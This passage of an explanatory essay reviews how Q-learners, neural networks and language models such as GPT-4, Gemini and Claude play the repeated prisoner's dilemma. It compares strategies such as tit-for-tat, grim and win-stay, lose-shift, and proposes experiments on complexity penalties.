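Bertrand and colleagues extended the proof to players who explore a little, showing that they reach a cooperative strategy with high probability if they also learn slowly. They then ran each combination of exploration rate and learning rate 100 times, with 2,000 rounds per run. Cooperation was common when both rates were low. When players took the less favoured action 20% of the time, no run ended in cooperation, because win-stay, lose-shift was no longer stable.

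A small neural network behaved similarly. It trained first against random play, which taught it to always defect, and then against itself while its exploration rate fell from 50% to 1%. After about 6,000 rounds of training, it had learned win-stay, lose-shift. This is the most complicated of the four cooperative rules and the one a single random unit could never play, so any simplicity bias the network had did not stop it from learning the rule.

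### Learners with separate tables

Two firms that let software set their prices would normally have separate learners, and each learner might keep exploring because markets change. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, simulated two such learners with one round of memory and constant exploration. These learners never settle permanently on a strategy, so the useful measure is how much time they spend on each one.

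The simulations covered 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, each run for 200 million rounds from ten different starting tables. In most of that range, the starting table made little difference by the end. Players spent most of their time in either mutual ALLD or mutual win-stay, lose-shift. ALLC and one other strategy also appeared for some payoffs, but Grim was practically absent.

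Comparing the losses from deviating against each strategy predicts which one dominates. With the standard payoffs, a player who cooperates against ALLD loses 1 immediately. A player who defects against win-stay, lose-shift gains 1 and then loses 2 in the next round, for a net loss of 2δ − 1. A larger loss makes random errors in the estimates less likely to reverse a player's preference. Since 2δ − 1 is always below 1, ALLD is better protected against these errors at these payoffs, however patient the players are.

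However, the balance is close. Meylahn and Schäfer's formula also includes exploration. If the payoff for mutual cooperation were 3.5 instead of 3 and players chose at random in a tenth of rounds, the formula predicts that win-stay, lose-shift would dominate when δ is above about 0.77. When compared with their simulations, the formula scored between 0.85 and 0.95 on a scale where perfect prediction scores 1 and always giving the same answer scores at most 0.5.

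The strategies learners reach also depend on what they can see. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) studies learners that respond only to the opponent's last move, so they cannot play win-stay, lose-shift. Under certain conditions on the starting population, they all reach either tit-for-tat or ALLD.

| Learners | What they remember | Chance of the less favoured action | Start | Result |
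|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players sharing a table | Last round | 0 | ALLD with optimistic estimates | Win-stay, lose-shift, by proof |
| Two players sharing a table | Last round | Varied | Optimistic estimates | Cooperation common at low rates, none in 100 runs at 20% |
| A neural network playing itself | Last round | Falls from 50% to 1% | ALLD, after random opponents | Win-stay, lose-shift |
| Two players with separate tables | Last round | 5% to 10% | Ten different tables | Mostly ALLD or win-stay, lose-shift, depending on payoffs and δ |
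| A population of reactive learners | Opponent's last move | Small and fixed | Population meets one of two conditions | Tit-for-tat or ALLD |

Starting estimates can affect which strategy Q-learners learn even in the repeated harmony game, where cooperating is better whatever the other player does. *Symmetric solution of the Bellman optimality equation for repeated harmony game* (2026) reports 1,000 trials for each of several sets of starting estimates. Q-learners that started with estimates of zero usually learned ALLC. Those that started near win-stay, lose-shift usually learned that strategy instead, although the two strategies have different numbers of states.

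These learners settle on a few simple rules because the experimenters allow only one round of memory, which leaves sixteen strategies. The payoffs and exploration then determine which of these the learners adopt, without any preference for simplicity. Exploration also produces many defections, so the learners keep using their punishing responses. A small penalty on states would therefore have much less effect here than it has on two machines that never make mistakes.

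### How language models play

A language model is a large neural network trained to predict text. Researchers give it a prompt that describes the game and the full history of play, then ask for its next move. Because the history is in every prompt, remembering an old defection does not reduce the model's payoff. Any bias toward simple strategies would have to come from training. Mingard and colleagues expect simplicity bias to matter for models such as GPT-4, but they think much of the recent progress comes from other biases.

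In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played ten-round games with neutral labels for the options. GPT-4 never cooperated again with an opponent that defected once and then always cooperated. When told that the other player could make mistakes, GPT-4 cooperated again from the third round. In the published version, Akata, Schulz and colleagues add games against people and conclude that the models do well in games that reward self-interest, like the prisoner's dilemma, and worse in games that require coordination.

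GPT-4's refusal to forgive looks like grim, but win-stay, lose-shift would also keep defecting against an opponent that cooperates. A return to cooperation after one round of punishment also fits two rules, tit-for-tat and Forgiver. If the opponent defects twice in a row, as the learner did in the experiment described earlier, the two rules in each pair respond differently. The table gives each rule's next three moves, starting in the round after the first defection.

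| Rule | One defection, then cooperation | Two defections, then cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| ALLC | C, C, C | C, C, C |
| Tit-for-tat | D, C, C | D, D, C |
| Forgiver | D, C, C | D, C, C |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | D, D, D | D, C, C |
| Grim | D, D, D | D, D, D |

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) placed language models in populations with ten standard strategies, including tit-for-tat, grim and win-stay-lose-shift. Each of the seven tournaments had five phases, and strategies that scored well gained copies in the next phase. The payoffs were the standard ones, except that defecting against a cooperator gave 5. The models knew the payoffs, their history with the current opponent, and the 10%, 25% or 75% chance that the match would end after each round.

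With these payoffs, two tit-for-tat players can deter defection if the chance of another round is at least two thirds. Win-stay, lose-shift can't deter it at any continuation probability below one. When the chance of another round is only 25%, no threat can deter defection, because even grim needs a chance of at least one half.

Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, which worked very badly against hostile opponents. Claude 3 Haiku, which played in only one tournament, was the quickest to restore cooperation, even after being exploited. It also outscored OpenAI's model when the two played each other.

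Later comparisons found even larger differences. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models from seven providers, with randomised labels for the moves. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's models were all between 69% and 72%, while Google's ranged from 8% to 57%. Some models defected in every round, and others cooperated even in the final round, when their opponent could no longer punish defection.

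In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people and several smaller models played with either a fixed partner or partners who were shuffled between rounds. Shuffling makes it much harder to punish a player who defected.

| Players | Cooperation with fixed partners | Cooperation with shuffled partners |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen | 100% | 100% |
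| Gemma | 93% | 88% |
| Phi | 28% | 50% |

People cooperated about half as often when their partners kept changing, as expected if they cooperated partly to avoid retaliation. No model's cooperation rate fell by more than five points. The models' cooperation therefore seems to depend little on the threat of punishment, at least in this experiment. Qwen's perfect record doesn't show that it was playing ALLC, because grim would have produced the same record if its partners also cooperated.

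### Whether the models are repeating tit-for-tat

Writing about the prisoner's dilemma often praises tit-for-tat, which won Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980. A language model might cooperate and retaliate because it learned from such text that this works, without any preference for simple strategies or any calculation about the game it is playing.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue against this explanation. Their matches ended at random, some opponents moved at random, and others were language models that no earlier literature discussed, so a memorised answer would have been of little use. In the almost 32,000 written explanations they collected, the models often discussed how long the match might last and what strategy the opponent was using. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that this reasoning influenced the models' moves.

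This is reasonable evidence that the models were not just reproducing one memorised strategy, but weaker evidence that they did not rely on familiarity with the game more generally. The prompts used the usual payoffs and the letters C and D, and several explanations depended on recognising an opponent as one of the classic strategies. A model that identifies grim from a few moves is drawing on training data about grim, even if it then chooses a sensible reply of its own.

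The variation between models is harder to explain by shared training data. Models from different companies were presumably all trained on many descriptions of tit-for-tat, yet one cooperates almost fifty times as often as another. These differences more likely come from later training, in which companies shape how a model responds to people. Simplicity also explains them poorly, since ALLD is among the simplest strategies in the game and many models rarely play it.

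The wording of the prompt can also change behaviour even when the payoffs stay the same. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) found that some players based on GPT-4o cooperated more in French than in Arabic or Mandarin Chinese. Translating the rules does not change how many states a strategy needs or what it earns, so associations in the training text are part of the explanation, though not necessarily associations with tit-for-tat.

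A better test would be to train otherwise identical models with and without text about repeated games. An easier one would be to disguise the game as an unfamiliar story and choose payoffs for which tit-for-tat is a poor strategy. If a model still copied its opponent's last move, the most likely reason would be its familiarity with tit-for-tat.

### Varying the charge itself

The most direct evidence on how complexity costs affect cooperation still comes from van Veelen and García. Their simulated machines, which were not neural networks, cooperated less as the cost per state rose. In a finite population, the probability of moving from one strategy to another changes continuously with this cost, so average cooperation should fall gradually as the cost rises from zero, without the sudden jump that tie-breaking models predict.

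An older simulation, in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* (McNally, Brown and Jackson, 2012), did penalize neural networks for their number of units. Populations of 50 networks played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for 50,000 generations. Each network could have up to ten units for computing and ten for memory, and mutations added and removed units. A network's fitness was its average payoff minus this penalty.

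The networks evolved strategies resembling ALLD, ALLC, tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift, as well as versions of grim that punished permanently only after more than one defection. Populations went through the familiar cycle from responsive strategies to ALLC to ALLD. Selection for larger networks was strongest while cooperation was rising from a low level, when networks benefited from distinguishing cooperators from defectors.

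Populations with larger networks cooperated slightly less on average (rank correlation −0.23), but their level of cooperation varied more and reached higher peaks. This doesn't show that a higher penalty would increase cooperation, because McNally and colleagues compared populations whose networks had grown to different sizes, and in these cycles cooperation affects network size as well as the reverse. Testing the penalty's effect requires setting the penalty independently.

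Such a test could use pairs of separately trained networks with memory units that carry information from round to round. The networks would receive the standard payoffs minus 0, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 per round for each memory unit they kept, and training could remove units. Each setting would need many runs from different starting weights, because the experiments with Q-learners show how much starting conditions can affect the outcome.

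The experimenters would also need to vary how often moves go wrong, including a setting with no mistakes after an initial learning period. If the charge works as it does in Rubinstein's model, it should destroy threats first and cooperation afterwards, and mistakes should protect both. To test this, the experimenters could pause training at regular intervals and give copies of each network the two tests described above, with one defection and with two. A network that had lost its threat would keep cooperating in both tests, whereas its ordinary matches could still show full cooperation and so would not reveal the loss.

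Finally, the experimenters could do separate runs without the charge and vary the simplicity bias, either by changing the spread of the starting weights, as Mingard and colleagues did, or by adding a weight penalty. They could then find the smallest machine that reproduces each trained network's moves and count its states. If a stronger bias made the machines smaller and removed threats in the same way as the charge, the theory of costly states would apply to ordinary trained networks. If only the charge had this effect, the theory would apply mainly to systems whose designers penalize memory use.
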